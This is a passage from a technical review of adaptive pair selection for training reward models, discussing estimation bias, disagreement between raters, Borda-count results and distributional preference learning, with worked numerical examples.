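In Zhou and Bıyık's test on crowd labels, no adaptive version beat its random counterpart. This is weaker evidence against adaptive selection than it may seem, because none of their methods predicted the crowd's choices well with either kind of selection. If a reward model can hardly learn from the answers, changing how the questions are picked will make little difference.

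### Why the results differ

Whether the answers came from humans or simulations doesn't explain the split by itself. Melo and colleagues and Zhao and Jun found gains with human choices, while Oh and colleagues found no consistent gain with AI judges. Noise may still play a part. Melo and colleagues put typical agreement between human labellers at 60% to 75%. If every disagreement came from a mistake, each labeller would be wrong 15% to 28% of the time. Zhou and Bıyık put their artificial rater's error rate at roughly 5% to 15%, although another passage in their paper describes a rater that always picks the better option. Noisy answers slow down random collection too, but they harm an adaptive rule more because it has to choose its next questions using the poor model those answers produced.

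Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs are enough for modern language models because the models are already capable and need only light steering. But adaptive selection helped models with 9 billion parameters in Asghari and colleagues' experiments and 8 billion in Melikidze and colleagues', slightly more than the largest model Oh and colleagues tested. None of these experiments used models near the current frontier, and Oh and colleagues leave open what happens above 70 billion parameters.

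The variety of the pool probably matters more. Thirty different language models produce some very good and some very bad answers, so a rule can find pairs with large quality gaps. Responses from a single model are more alike, but a rule can still gain something by avoiding near-duplicates. In an example from Asghari and colleagues, a prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. Their algorithm rated "Positive" against "Positive sentiment" as the least informative pair, and "positive" against "Neutral" as the most informative. With random choice, some questions would be wasted on pairs like the first.

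A poor uncertainty estimate can also cancel the benefit. Gleave and Irving found that BALD failed to beat random selection, which Melo and colleagues attribute to poor estimates and batches full of redundant pairs. Zhou and Bıyık's results, which ranged from −0.02 to +0.12 with the same selection formula, also suggest that the quality of the estimate matters. The rule that Oh and colleagues tested doesn't estimate uncertainty about the reward at all, so its failure is little evidence against BALD or D-optimal selection. A good estimate isn't sufficient, since Melikidze and colleagues used the same kind of ensemble for all five adaptive rules and three of them still did worse than random choice in fine-tuning.

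Researchers also measure success at different points. When Zhou and Bıyık used their reward models to train robot controllers, the controllers performed about equally well, even though some of the reward models predicted preferences much better than others. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) proposes choosing pairs by their effect on the final trained model instead of their effect on reward accuracy. A developer who cares only about the final model should therefore give less weight to savings that researchers have shown only for reward accuracy.

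The case for adaptive selection is strongest when human answers are expensive, the pool is fixed and varied, and the selection rule accounts for both uncertainty and redundancy. Under those conditions, it is reasonable to hope for a saving of about a third, though planners should confirm it in a pilot. For online DPO with a cheap AI judge, random pairs are the better default.

The risk of distortion also depends on whether the rule chooses prompts or only responses. Asghari and colleagues and Melikidze and colleagues asked one question about every prompt and let the rule choose which two responses to compare, so the mix of topics matched the pool, although the rule could still favour some value dimensions. The rules used by Melo and colleagues and by Zhao and Jun also choose the prompts, so their savings come with a risk of distorting the mix of topics.

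### What an average score cannot show

All these experiments report averages, such as overall accuracy or win rate, and an average can rise while results get worse for some people. Suppose 90% of the held-out answers come from one group of raters and 10% from another, and a reward model fitted to random pairs predicts 70% of each group's choices. If adaptive selection raises accuracy to 73% for the larger group and lowers it to 50%, no better than chance, for the smaller group, overall accuracy still rises to 70.7%.

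Oh and colleagues, Asghari and colleagues, and Melikidze and colleagues had no human raters who could belong to different groups. Zhao and Jun used human choices, as did Melo and colleagues, but both scored them all together. Zhou and Bıyık acknowledge that the approximations in their method might neglect minority preferences, but did not measure this. The negative results have the same limitation, because a rule that only ties with random choice on average may still have helped one group at another's expense.

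## How asking near-ties changes the weights of value dimensions

Market researchers chose preference questions adaptively decades before AI developers did, and they have already argued about whether doing so distorts the results. In conjoint analysis, a researcher describes products by their features, asks people to compare the products, and works out how much each feature adds to a person's liking. Those amounts are weights, like a reward model's weights on frankness or caution.

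Adaptive conjoint analysis (ACA), a program from Sawtooth Software, chooses questions using a method that dates from the late 1970s. It first asks people to state how important each feature is to them ("self-explicated" questions). It then shows each person pairs of products that they should like almost equally, based on their answers so far, and asks how strongly they prefer one to the other. Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, found that this search for near-ties makes the estimated weights too high, and that small weights rise proportionally more than large ones. This distorts the relative weights of value dimensions, and it can happen even when everyone has the same preferences.

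### The winner's curse

A program that searches for near-ties tends to pick pairs whose difference in liking it has underestimated. This resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner of an item worth the same to every bidder is usually someone who overestimated its value, and so pays too much. Suppose ten pairs each have a true difference in liking of 5, and the program's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The smallest of the ten estimates will average about 3.5. The program selects that pair because it looks the most balanced, but it looks that way only because of error. The person's answer will average 5, and the program will adjust the weights to account for the discrepancy.

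Hauser and Toubia worked out the consequences for products with two features. The same arithmetic applies to a rater whose true weights are 3 for frankness and 2 for warmth. The first question asks the rater to compare a frank response with a warm one. The rater's stated preference for the frank one is 3 − 2 = 1, plus an error that is +2 or −2 with equal chance. Later answers contain no error.

If the error is +2, the first answer is 3. Frankness now seems to matter more than warmth, so the most balanced question left compares two equally frank responses, one of them warmer. The rater answers 2, and the program sets warmth at 2 and frankness at 2 + 3 = 5. If the error is −2, the first answer is −1. Warmth now seems to matter more, so the next question compares two equally warm responses, one of them franker. The rater answers 3, and the program sets frankness at 3 and warmth at 3 + 1 = 4.

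| First error | First answer | Second question and answer | Frankness | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 3 | warmth alone: 2 | 5 | 2 |
| −2 | −1 | frankness alone: 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Average estimate | | | 4 | 3 |
| True weight | | | 3 | 2 |

Both weights rise by 1, which is a third of the frankness weight and half of the warmth weight. Frankness should count 1.5 times as much as warmth, but its average estimate is only 1.33 times as high.

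A fixed questionnaire would not have this bias. If the second question were always about warmth, the frankness estimate would be 5 or 1, which averages to the correct 3. The adaptive rule never produces the estimate of 1, because an error of −2 switches the second question to frankness. The error then raises the warmth estimate instead.

The proof in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis Technical Appendix* covers any error that averages zero. If $w_1$ is the larger weight, $w_2$ the smaller one and $f(e)$ the probability density of the first error, each weight rises on average by

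$$B = \int_{w_2-w_1}^{\infty} e\,f(e)\,de.$$

$B$ is the same for both weights, so it is a larger fraction of the smaller weight. $B$ is zero if the error cannot reverse the apparent order of the two features. With an error of ±0.5 in the example, the second question would always be about warmth and neither estimate would be biased.

### Simulations and a field test

To study more features, Hauser and Toubia simulated 1,000 respondents with identical true weights of 10, 20 and so on up to 100, and let ACA choose 20 questions for each. The average estimate was 11.8 for the feature worth 10 (18% too high) and 111.6 for the feature worth 100 (12% too high). Price was one of the small weights, so its larger percentage inflation made the other features look less valuable in money. Respondents would have paid $150 for the best feature, but the estimates implied $142. A manufacturer who could add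 it for $145 would have wrongly left it out.

To isolate the cause, the researchers ran ACA with and without its search for near-ties, on true weights spread between 0 and 100. The average bias was 4.21 with the search and 0.11 without it. They then kept the near-tied questions that ACA had chosen but drew new random errors for the answers. The bias fell to 0.20, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Near-ties alone therefore do not cause the bias. It appears when the same errors that influenced the choice of questions are also present in the answers used to estimate the weights. The bias grew over roughly the first 20 questions and then levelled off, so a moderately longer questionnaire would not have removed it.

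Small weights are distorted more in these larger problems because a program often builds a near-tie by balancing two minor features against a major one. If the side with the two minor features wins by more than the program predicted, the update raises two small weights and lowers one large weight.

The field evidence is less clear. In a study of laptop bags, 88 people answered a fixed set of questions and 80 answered questions chosen by ACA. The average weight was 42% higher in the ACA group. A handle appeared to be worth $27.91 to the ACA group and $15.54 to the other group, so a manufacturer who charges $20 for a handle would make opposite decisions depending on the method. But the bias in simulations was only about 12% to 18%, so something else probably contributed, and the groups consisted of different people. The study suggests that the method of choosing questions matters in practice,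 but it doesn't confirm the theory's prediction that small weights increase more, because the difference was not significant.

Near-ties didn't make these answers more informative. They help with choices because $p(1-p)$ is high, but a rating has no such term, since its noise is about the same for close and lopsided pairs. Hauser and Toubia estimated that ACA was 26.5% less efficient than a fixed design. They also found response errors 16% larger on the ACA questions when they tested the popular idea that hard questions make people think more carefully. They still considered the bias modest, about the same size as ordinary response error, and expected it to affect only decisions that depend on precise weights.

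### When people differ

A separate problem appears when people have different weights and the researcher fits one set to all of them, even if every rater answers without error. Suppose half the raters give frankness a weight of 3 and caution a weight of 1, and the other half the reverse. The first question compares a frank response with a cautious one, and the answers are +2 and −2, which average zero. The program then asks each rater about the quality that matters less to them, because that question is closer to a tie, and everyone answers 1. A single set of weights fitted to these answers puts both qualities at 1, although the true average is 2 for each.

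Fitting each rater separately would give the right result. The first group's answers imply 1 for caution and 1 + 2 = 3 for frankness, and the second group's imply the reverse. The pooled estimate is wrong because, for each quality, the program asked only the people who cared least about it.

In Hauser and Toubia's simulation of this effect, the pooled weights were 41% too low. The weight of the least valued feature fell 60%, from 9.3 to 3.7, and that of the most valued fell 37%, from 99.9 to 63.0. Redrawing the response errors did not change the shortfall. Redrawing people's weights but keeping the same questions eliminated it, because the questions no longer matched the people answering them. The laptop study had a similar pattern. Averaged over individual fits, the weights were higher with ACA than with fixed questions, but they were 53% lower when the researchers pooled everyone's answers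 into one fit.

The winner's curse raises estimates and this selection effect lowers them, but the two won't necessarily cancel. The winner's curse depends on how noisy the answers are, while the selection effect depends on how much people disagree, which can vary widely between features.

### The likelihood principle

Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, accepted that adaptive questions bias the estimates in simulations like these. They argued that an analyst can nevertheless ignore the problem once the answers are in. Their argument relies on the likelihood principle, which holds that all the information the data contain about the weights is in the likelihood, meaning the probability of the observed data under each possible set of weights. For a survey with questions $q_1,\dots,q_T$, answers $y_1,\dots,y_T$ and weights $w$, the likelihood is

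$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(q_t \mid \text{earlier questions and answers}) \times P(y_t \mid q_t, w).$$

The program chooses each question using only the earlier questions and answers, so the likelihood factor for that choice doesn't contain $w$. If the selection rule involves no randomness, the factor is 1. Because the factor is the same for every set of weights, the analyst can fit the answers as if someone had fixed the questions in advance.

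In the frankness and warmth example, suppose the recorded answers are 3 to the first question and 2 to the later question about warmth. The later answer has no error, so the warmth weight is 2. The first error was either +2 or −2, so the frankness weight is either 3 or 7. Both fit the record equally well, whether or not the second question was adaptive. An analyst with no other reason to prefer one would estimate 5.

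This estimate can be sound even though the procedure is biased, because soundness and bias are judged over different sets of cases. Hauser and Toubia hold the true weights fixed and average over all the answers a rater might have given, whereas Liu, Otter and Allenby hold the answers fixed and consider all the weights that might have produced them. Suppose raters with a frankness weight of 3 and raters with a frankness weight of 7 are equally common, and both give warmth a weight of 2. If half of the records with answers of 3 and 2 come from each kind of rater, a frankness estimate of 5 is correct on average for those records. Among raters whose true weights are 3 for frankness and 2 for warmth, the estimates still average 4 and 3.

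The analyst also can't fix the estimate by subtracting 1. For a rater with weights of 7 and 2, an error of 2 never reverses the apparent order, so the estimate is already unbiased and subtracting 1 would bias it.

Liu, Otter and Allenby regard repeated-sampling experiments as useful for designing studies, so the two positions are easier to combine than the dispute suggests. A developer deciding whether to use a near-tie rule has not collected any answers yet, and should care how the rule performs over the many datasets it might produce. An auditor who wants to know whether a method tends to underrate caution should care about this too. But a developer fitting a reward to answers already collected can leave the selection rule out of the likelihood if two conditions hold.

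One condition is that the model describes how people actually answer. If it doesn't, the fit depends on which pairs are selected, as in the earlier example of medical and mourning prompts. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI judge's errors may cancel out on representative pairs but not on actively selected ones. The condition also fails in the case of the 41% shortfall, because a model with one set of weights is wrong for people whose weights differ.

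The other condition is that the fit includes every answer the program used to choose questions. If some are missing, the analyst doesn't know why the program asked a particular question, so the probability of that question depends on what the missing answers might have been, and therefore on the weights.

Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020), in *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts*, attribute the bias that Hauser and Toubia found to leaving the self-explicated answers out of the fit. Those answers were missing from the simulation with weights of 10 to 100. But including every answer in the fit doesn't remove the repeated-sampling bias. In an example by Liu, Otter and Allenby, from conference proceedings published by Sawtooth Software (2008), each simulated person answers three questions, the first two answers determine the third question, and all three answers enter the fit. With true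 weights of 1 and 2, the estimates average 1.198 and 2.406. Both are about 20% too high, so the ratio between them hardly changes. How much the winner's curse affects relative weights therefore depends on the selection rule.

With enough data, the bias should disappear if the model is right. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) proves that a Bayesian version of the Bradley–Terry model converges on the true scores under adaptive selection, as long as every pair keeps receiving a share of the comparisons. Occasional random questions are enough to ensure this. The paper also notes that estimates can be biased before they converge, and cites a warning that adaptive pairing can inflate measures of reliability. It is about marking student essays, where each essay has its own score. A reward model shares its weights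 across pairs, so it needs only enough information about every weight. But a collection with about one answer per weight, as in the earlier example, is too small to rely on a large-sample guarantee.

### What carries over to reward models

Most reward data record only which response the rater picked, and Hauser and Toubia found no comparable bias when people simply choose. They simulated 200 people who each answered 16 questions by picking one of four products. Adaptive and fixed questions led to similar errors for both small and large weights. A likely reason is that a choice doesn't record how much better the rater thinks an option is, so a careless rater can pick the wrong option but can't exaggerate the gap.

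This evidence is reassuring but limited, because it comes from only one selection algorithm, and not one that developers use for reward models. Danaf and colleagues review other research on adaptive choice surveys, in which some researchers reported accurate estimates and others found bias. One of those who found bias did so only when fitting a model to several people together, not when fitting each person separately, which suggests that pooling caused it. For ordinary comparison pairs, then, the winner's curse looks like a minor risk, and differences between raters deserve more attention.

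Choices between nearly tied responses also provide little information about the overall size of the weights. If two responses tie exactly, doubling every weight still predicts a tie, so the choice provides none. That size matters in training because the trained model depends on the reward divided by $\tau$. A developer who collected almost only near-ties could estimate the ratio of frankness to caution well but still be unsure how strongly to apply either. Including some moderately lopsided pairs would solve this.

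The original worry applies again when raters also record how much better one response is. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that datasets increasingly include such grades, from "negligibly better" to "significantly better", and describes how developers use them. The developers of Llama 2 tried requiring a score gap of up to 3 extra points for strong preferences. Others give strong preferences more influence on the fit, or convert each grade into a probability, such as 95% for "significantly better" and 65% for "negligibly better". Under the Bradley–Terry model, those probabilities correspond to score differences of about 2.9 and 0.6.

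The grade then works much like an ACA rating, and an exaggerated one can affect both the choice of later questions and the fit itself. The likelihood argument is weaker here because, as Afsharrad and colleagues point out, these methods have no underlying model of how people assign grades, so a developer can't easily claim that the model is right. Their own method at least supplies such a model by estimating the boundaries between grades from the data. A developer who collects grades adaptively could also fit a second reward to the choices alone, without the grades, and check whether the relative weights change.

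Discarding early rounds is a smaller problem for a standard reward model than for a conjoint study. If all raters share one set of weights and the model is right, a later answer depends only on the pair being compared and those weights. Fitting only the later answers wastes data, but the estimates still converge on the true weights. This no longer holds when the model gives raters their own weights, as a personalised reward model might.

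Danaf and colleagues demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated people choosing travel plans. The first two menus were random, and later menus offered each person plans that suited their earlier choices. With all the answers in the fit, the estimated average weight on public transport stayed close to the true value of 1, whether the fit used two menus or sixteen. When the researchers left out the two random menus, the estimate was 1.91 from one later menu, 1.33 from two, 1.04 from six and 1.00 from ten. Without the early answers, the model could not account for people being shown certain plans because they already liked them. These menus offered favourites instead of near-ties, so the error may differ in size when queries are near-ties. A similar problem arises if a developer uses raters' answers on other topics to help choose their medical prompts, then fits personalised weights to their medical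 answers alone.

Pooling is the most serious of these risks when the selection rule tailors questions to each rater. Suppose again that half the raters weight frankness 3 and caution 1, and the other half the reverse. The first group sees pairs in which one response is one unit franker and the other is three units more cautious. The second group sees pairs in which one response is three units franker and the other is one unit more cautious. Each group values the two responses in its pairs equally, so its answers split evenly. A single Bradley–Terry reward can match both splits only by giving frankness and caution a weight of zero, as if no rater cared about either. If the developer had sent both kinds of pair to raters at random, the same model would have given each quality a weight of about 0.55.

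Many adaptive systems avoid this version of the problem because they use a reward model fitted to all raters to choose the next pair, then send it to whichever rater is available. The choice of question therefore depends little on that rater's own preferences. A developer who does tailor questions to individual raters should record who gave each answer and fit weights for each rater before averaging them.

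## Fitting one reward to groups that disagree

A single reward fitted to raters with different values can mislead even if the developer never tailors questions to individual raters. The fitted reward depends on which pairs the raters see, and collecting more answers doesn't remove that dependence.

### Two groups and one weight

Suppose 70% of raters like frankness and give it a weight of +2, while the other 30% find it harsh and give it a weight of −2. Each rater follows the Bradley–Terry model, and the developer sends every pair to a randomly drawn rater. If one response is a unit franker than the other, 88% of the majority and 12% of the minority choose it, so the overall fraction choosing it is 0.652. A reward with a single frankness weight reproduces that fraction if the weight is $\ln(0.652/0.348)$, or 0.63. If the responses differ by four units, nearly everyone in the majority chooses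 the franker one and nearly everyone in the minority chooses the other. The fraction is then 0.700, and the fitted weight is $\ln(0.700/0.300)/4$, or 0.21.

| Difference in frankness | Majority choosing the franker response | Minority choosing it | All raters | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 45% | 52.0% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 88% | 12% | 65.2% | 0.63 |
| 4 | nearly 100% | nearly 0% | 70.0% | 0.21 |

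The weight falls because the Bradley–Terry model assumes that agreement approaches 100% as the difference grows, but here it levels off at 70%. The model can fit the 30% who keep disagreeing only by shrinking the weight. For very small differences, the logistic curve is almost straight, so the two groups' preferences average out and the fitted weight is close to the true average of 0.8. But small differences require many more answers. Estimating the weight with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 40,000 answers when the responses differ by 0.1 and about 440 when they differ by 1.

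Now suppose half the pairs in the pool differ by one unit and half by four. Representative answers give a weight of 0.24. At that weight, the model predicts a rate of 0.56 for the small differences and 0.72 for the large ones, so uncertainty sampling selects the small ones. The weight then rises towards 0.63, which makes the model even more certain about the large differences, so uncertainty sampling never selects them again. Fisher information, which also depends on the size of the difference, is 13 times as high for the large differences at the start and about five times as high at a weight of 0.63. A rule based on it therefore keeps selecting the large differences, and the weight settles near 0.21.

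Collecting more answers would only make the estimate of either weight more precise, and the difference between the two weights can change which response the reward ranks higher. Suppose every rater also gives clarity a weight of 0.4, which the developer has learned from separate pairs, and that one response is a unit franker while the other is a unit clearer. The franker response scores higher after uncertainty sampling, by 0.63 to 0.4, but the clearer one scores higher after information-based selection, by 0.4 to 0.21. If a developer trains a language model with $\tau = 0.5$, the first reward multiplies the odds of the franker response by about 1.6, and the second divides them by about 1.5.

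Uncertainty sampling causes much more distortion here, since 0.63 is far from the representative 0.24, but it also gives the more defensible ranking. If the developer asked the raters about this trade directly, 61% would choose the franker response, and the average weights favour it too, by 0.8 to 0.4. A reward fitted to representative pairs is the best single-weight summary of choices across that pool, but not necessarily the best summary of what people value. Near-ties don't always have this advantage, because in a pool with many value dimensions, uncertainty sampling also picks pairs with large differences that happen to cancel out.

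### Why a more flexible reward does not fix this

A more flexible reward model, such as one built on a larger language model, would not fix the poor fit of a single weight per quality. Suppose the model can give every response whatever score fits best, and consider five responses with frankness from 0 to 4. To match the raters' choices between neighbours, the score has to rise by 0.63 at each step. The frankest response must then score 2.52 above the least frank, which predicts that 93% of raters will choose it. Only 70% do, which requires a gap of 0.85. No set of scores can have both steps of 0.63 and a total gap of 0.85.

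Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives the general test. Each choice rate $p$ is converted into log-odds, $\ln[p/(1-p)]$, which are then added up around any loop of compared responses, such as A against B, B against C and C against A. Scores can reproduce every rate only if each loop sums to zero. Xing applied this test to human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people choose between two models' answers, and found loops whose sums were too far from zero for sampling noise to explain. Xing attributes this to voters noticing some differences more easily than others, but disagreement between voters could produce the same pattern.

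When no reward fits exactly, the compromise depends on each pair's share of the answers, as in the example of medical and mourning prompts. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the compromise minimises the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real and predicted choice rates, weighted by those shares. The divergence is zero when two rates match and grows as the difference between them increases.

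### The Borda count

For one particular mix of pairs, theorists can say exactly what the compromise is. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what they call hidden context: anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive as input, such as who the rater is. They assume that the developer draws pairs uniformly at random, has unlimited answers and can give each response any score. The fitted reward then ranks responses by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. For a response $a$ in a set $\mathcal A$, it is

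$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal A} p(a,b),$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers $a$ to $b$. In other words, responses rank by how often they win against a random opponent.

In their model, the Borda count also equals the average percentile at which raters place the response, so it reflects position but not strength of feeling. Their example is an advice chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from well-off families. The well-off applicants slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, while poorer applicants need the information badly. Answers that mention the grant have a higher average benefit but a lower Borda count. The two rankings agree when disagreement amounts to random variation of the same kind for every response. They can differ even when the majority in every pair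 prefers the response with the higher average benefit.

All of this depends on drawing pairs uniformly, which an adaptive rule does not do. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to the case where some responses appear more often than others. The win rate then weights each opponent by how often it appears. In one of the paper's examples, two equally common types of rater value three responses as follows.

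| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Response 2 beats response 1 very slightly more than half the time. Against response 3, response 1 wins 57% of the time and response 2 wins 52%, so sampling response 3 more often raises response 1 relative to response 2. When response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled responses, the learned ranking puts response 2 first. At 4%, it puts response 1 first, even though nobody's values have changed and the data are unlimited.

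Shirali and colleagues also checked how common such reversals might be, using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center opinion surveys. They estimated how much different groups of respondents valued each answer option, then varied how often each option appeared as an opponent. The Borda ranking could change in 306 questions, about 20%, and the top option could change in 136. In half the cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough. The comparisons were simulated from survey answers, and the changes in sampling did not come from a real selection rule, so the 20% indicates how fragile the rankings are and is not a forecast for reward models.

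Adaptive rules go further than showing some responses more often, because they choose who meets whom. The fitted reward still satisfies a simple condition for each response $a$:

$$\sum_b w(a,b)\,\big[p(a,b) - \sigma(r(a)-r(b))\big] = 0.$$

The fitted reward correctly predicts each response's total number of wins across the pairs that raters saw. When those pairs are selected adaptively, matching these totals no longer implies that the reward ranks responses by Borda count.

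In an example from Xing, raters prefer A to B and A to C by log-odds of 0.1 each, or 52.5% of the time, and prefer B to C by log-odds of 0.5, or 62% of the time. A wins both of its contests, but if the developer asks about the three pairs equally often, the fit ranks B first because B's large win over C raises its average. Solving the same equations with other shares shows that A moves ahead once more than about half of the questions compare A with B. Uncertainty sampling would ask about that pair this often, because its predicted contest is the closest of the three. So here, too, an adaptive rule moves the reward away from the representative one and improves the ranking.

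*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the worst case by dividing the best achievable average utility by the average utility of the trained model. For RLHF and DPO, this ratio can grow exponentially with how sharply raters' choices respond to utility, or have no upper limit, depending on how the developer samples pairs. Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a game between two players, has a much smaller worst-case ratio that holds for any distribution of pairs.

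### Simulations with the wrong choice model

Disagreement between raters is only one source of misspecification. A model can also be wrong about how a single person chooses. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, simulated people deciding whether to accept a gamble. Each of 200 random gambles offered a chance $p$ of winning an amount $G$ and otherwise a loss of $L$, and the alternative was to receive nothing. The fitted model was a simple form of expected utility theory, which values a gamble at

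$$V = pG^{\alpha} - (1-p)L^{\alpha}$$

and makes acceptance more likely as $V$ rises. Only $\alpha$ was unknown. An algorithm picked 100 gambles in turn by expected information gain, the quantity that BALD measures, and the researchers compared it with random choice over 1,000 simulations. They scored each fitted model on how well it predicted answers to all 200 gambles.

When the simulated people followed expected utility theory, both methods approached the best possible predictions, and adaptive choice did so faster. The researchers then made the simulated people follow cumulative prospect theory, in which losses can count up to twice as much as gains and people misjudge probabilities. For example, the fitted model values an even chance of winning or losing $10 at zero for every $\alpha$, so it always predicts 50% acceptance. A person with an $\alpha$ of 0.5 who counts losses double, but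 judges probabilities correctly, would accept about 17% of the time. Adaptive choice now led to worse predictions than random choice, and the gap had not closed after 100 answers. The gap was generally larger when the model was further from the truth. The fitting used every question and answer, as the likelihood-principle argument requires, so the harm came from the wrong choice model.

The harm disappeared when Sloman and colleagues had the fitted model assume that people's answers were much noisier than they were. In a separate experiment with linear regression, they gave the model that assumed more noise the same questions the original algorithm had picked, and most of the harm still disappeared. The benefit therefore came mostly from the more cautious fit rather than from better questions. In a third set of simulations, with logistic regression, assuming more noise reduced the harm but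 did not eliminate it.

Reward-model developers can't copy this remedy directly. Making the Bradley–Terry curve ten times flatter has no effect if the fit can make every weight ten times larger. In the gambling model, $\alpha$ had to lie between 0 and 1, so the fit could not compensate. A developer could get a similar effect by limiting the size of the weights, or by assuming that some share of answers is random. Either way, the model learns less from each answer, so adaptive selection saves fewer queries.

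### Simulated moral preferences

In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of failures. They were motivated by decisions such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. In an earlier study they cite, people changed their answers to some repeated kidney questions 10–18% of the time, and many people's weights shifted from one day to the next.

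The researchers simulated 50 people at a time, each answering between 5 and 50 comparisons of cases with up to 15 features. They fitted a linear model and compared random questions with BALD and with a form of uncertainty sampling that picks the comparison closest to the model's decision boundary. They measured the share of 1,000 new comparisons that the model predicted correctly.

| What went wrong | Where adaptive choice still won | Where it tied or lost |
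|---|---|---|
| The person's preferences changed partway through | BALD, with 5 features, usually within 20 answers of the change | both rules, with 10 features and a change after 20 or 30 answers |
| The person used if-then rules that the linear model can't express | BALD, slightly, with many features | both rules, with few features |
| The person's weights on features depended on other features | both rules, when there were few such interactions | the advantage shrank as interactions increased |
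| The person used features missing from the model | both rules, when few were missing | the advantage shrank as more were missing |
| Random error in each answer | BALD, even with large errors | the decision-boundary rule, with large errors |
| Random variation in the person's weights | almost nowhere | both rules, at nearly every level of variation |

The last row is the most relevant to a crowd of raters. In that simulation, the person draws new weights before every comparison, which produces the same data as a crowd in which every answer comes from a different person. BALD performed well when the answers contained errors but gave no benefit when the values themselves varied. But the simulated weights were scattered around a common centre, so the result may not apply to a population split into two opposed camps.

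Keswani and colleagues mostly found that misspecification erased the advantage of adaptive choice, whereas Sloman and colleagues found lasting harm. Their different measures may explain part of this disagreement. Keswani and colleagues counted correct predictions, so a correct prediction made with 51% confidence counted as much as one made with 99%. Sloman and colleagues used a score that heavily penalises confident mistakes. In the example with two groups, weights of 0.63 and 0.21 predict the same winner in every pair that differs only in frankness, so counting correct predictions on those pairs would not distinguish the two weights.

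### Richer models and what they need

A developer who knows which group each rater belongs to can instead fit a separate weight for each group. The majority's weight then comes out at +2 and the minority's at −2 whichever pairs they answer, so the selection rule affects only how quickly the estimates converge. The developer can average the two weights in proportion to group size to get 0.8, or openly choose another combination.

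Without rater identities, a richer model can fit perfectly and still misdescribe people. Suppose that 40% of raters give frankness a weight of +2 and the other 60% answer at random. The franker response then wins at a rate of

$$0.3 + 0.4\,\sigma(2z)$$

for a difference of $z$ units. The original population, with 70% at +2 and 30% at −2, produces exactly the same rate for every $z$. A developer who adds a parameter for random answers would therefore get the same result from any mix of pairs, which removes the distortion. But the model would describe firm opponents of frankness as careless clickers, and no quantity of anonymous answers could correct it.

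Siththaranjan and colleagues' own proposal also works without identities. Distributional preference learning gives each response a range of possible scores. In one version, the model outputs an average $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the chance that $a$ beats $b$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The researchers tried it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, where some raters had judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. They hid this fact from the model. The share of variation in scores that the responses themselves explained was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined, so the method detected the conflict.

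They also tested whether rewards scored a harmful response to a "jailbreak" prompt above a safe one. An ordinary reward trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher for 25% of prompts. Another version of the distributional reward did so for 32% when responses were judged by their average score, but for only 13% when they were judged by the low end of their score range. This version's accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary reward. Using the low end suits safety, where one serious objection may be enough to reject a response. For frankness, the same rule would penalise any response that a minority dislikes, even if the majority strongly prefers it.

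The fit of a distributional reward model also depends on which pairs the selection rule picks, because the model is still misspecified. Its formula treats the scores of the two responses as independent, but the same rater judges both. In the example with two groups, if the responses have frankness 3 and 4, the formula predicts that 53% of raters will choose the franker one, even when given the correct averages and standard deviations. In fact, 65% do.

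Linking answers from the same rater supplies some of the missing information, as it does for divided and indifferent pairs. Shirali and colleagues use these linked answers to estimate how much raters differ on a pair and to correct DPO accordingly. They also tested a more demanding design, in which every type of rater labels every pair. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on data relabelled by three simulated types, who liked long, short or medium-length text. A reward trained on anonymous labels matched the true average of the three types on 89.6% of test pairs. A reward trained only on labels that all three types agreed on matched it on 93.9%.

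The number of linked answers needed depends on the goal. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, want to rank alternatives by their average value to people. One answer per person cannot do this in general. If 70% of raters prefer a response by 1 point and 30% dislike it by 3, the average is −0.2, yet the response wins 53% of the time. Asking the same person the same question repeatedly reveals how strongly they feel. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed per person and task grows as $\log(1/\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in average value that the ranking has to resolve. One of their methods randomises the number of repeats. In simulations it needed between one and about two on average, although some people had to answer more. An early Chatbot Arena dataset has fewer than three votes per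 user, and those votes were on whatever each user chose to ask. The theory also assumes that repeated answers are independent, which is doubtful when people can remember their earlier answers.

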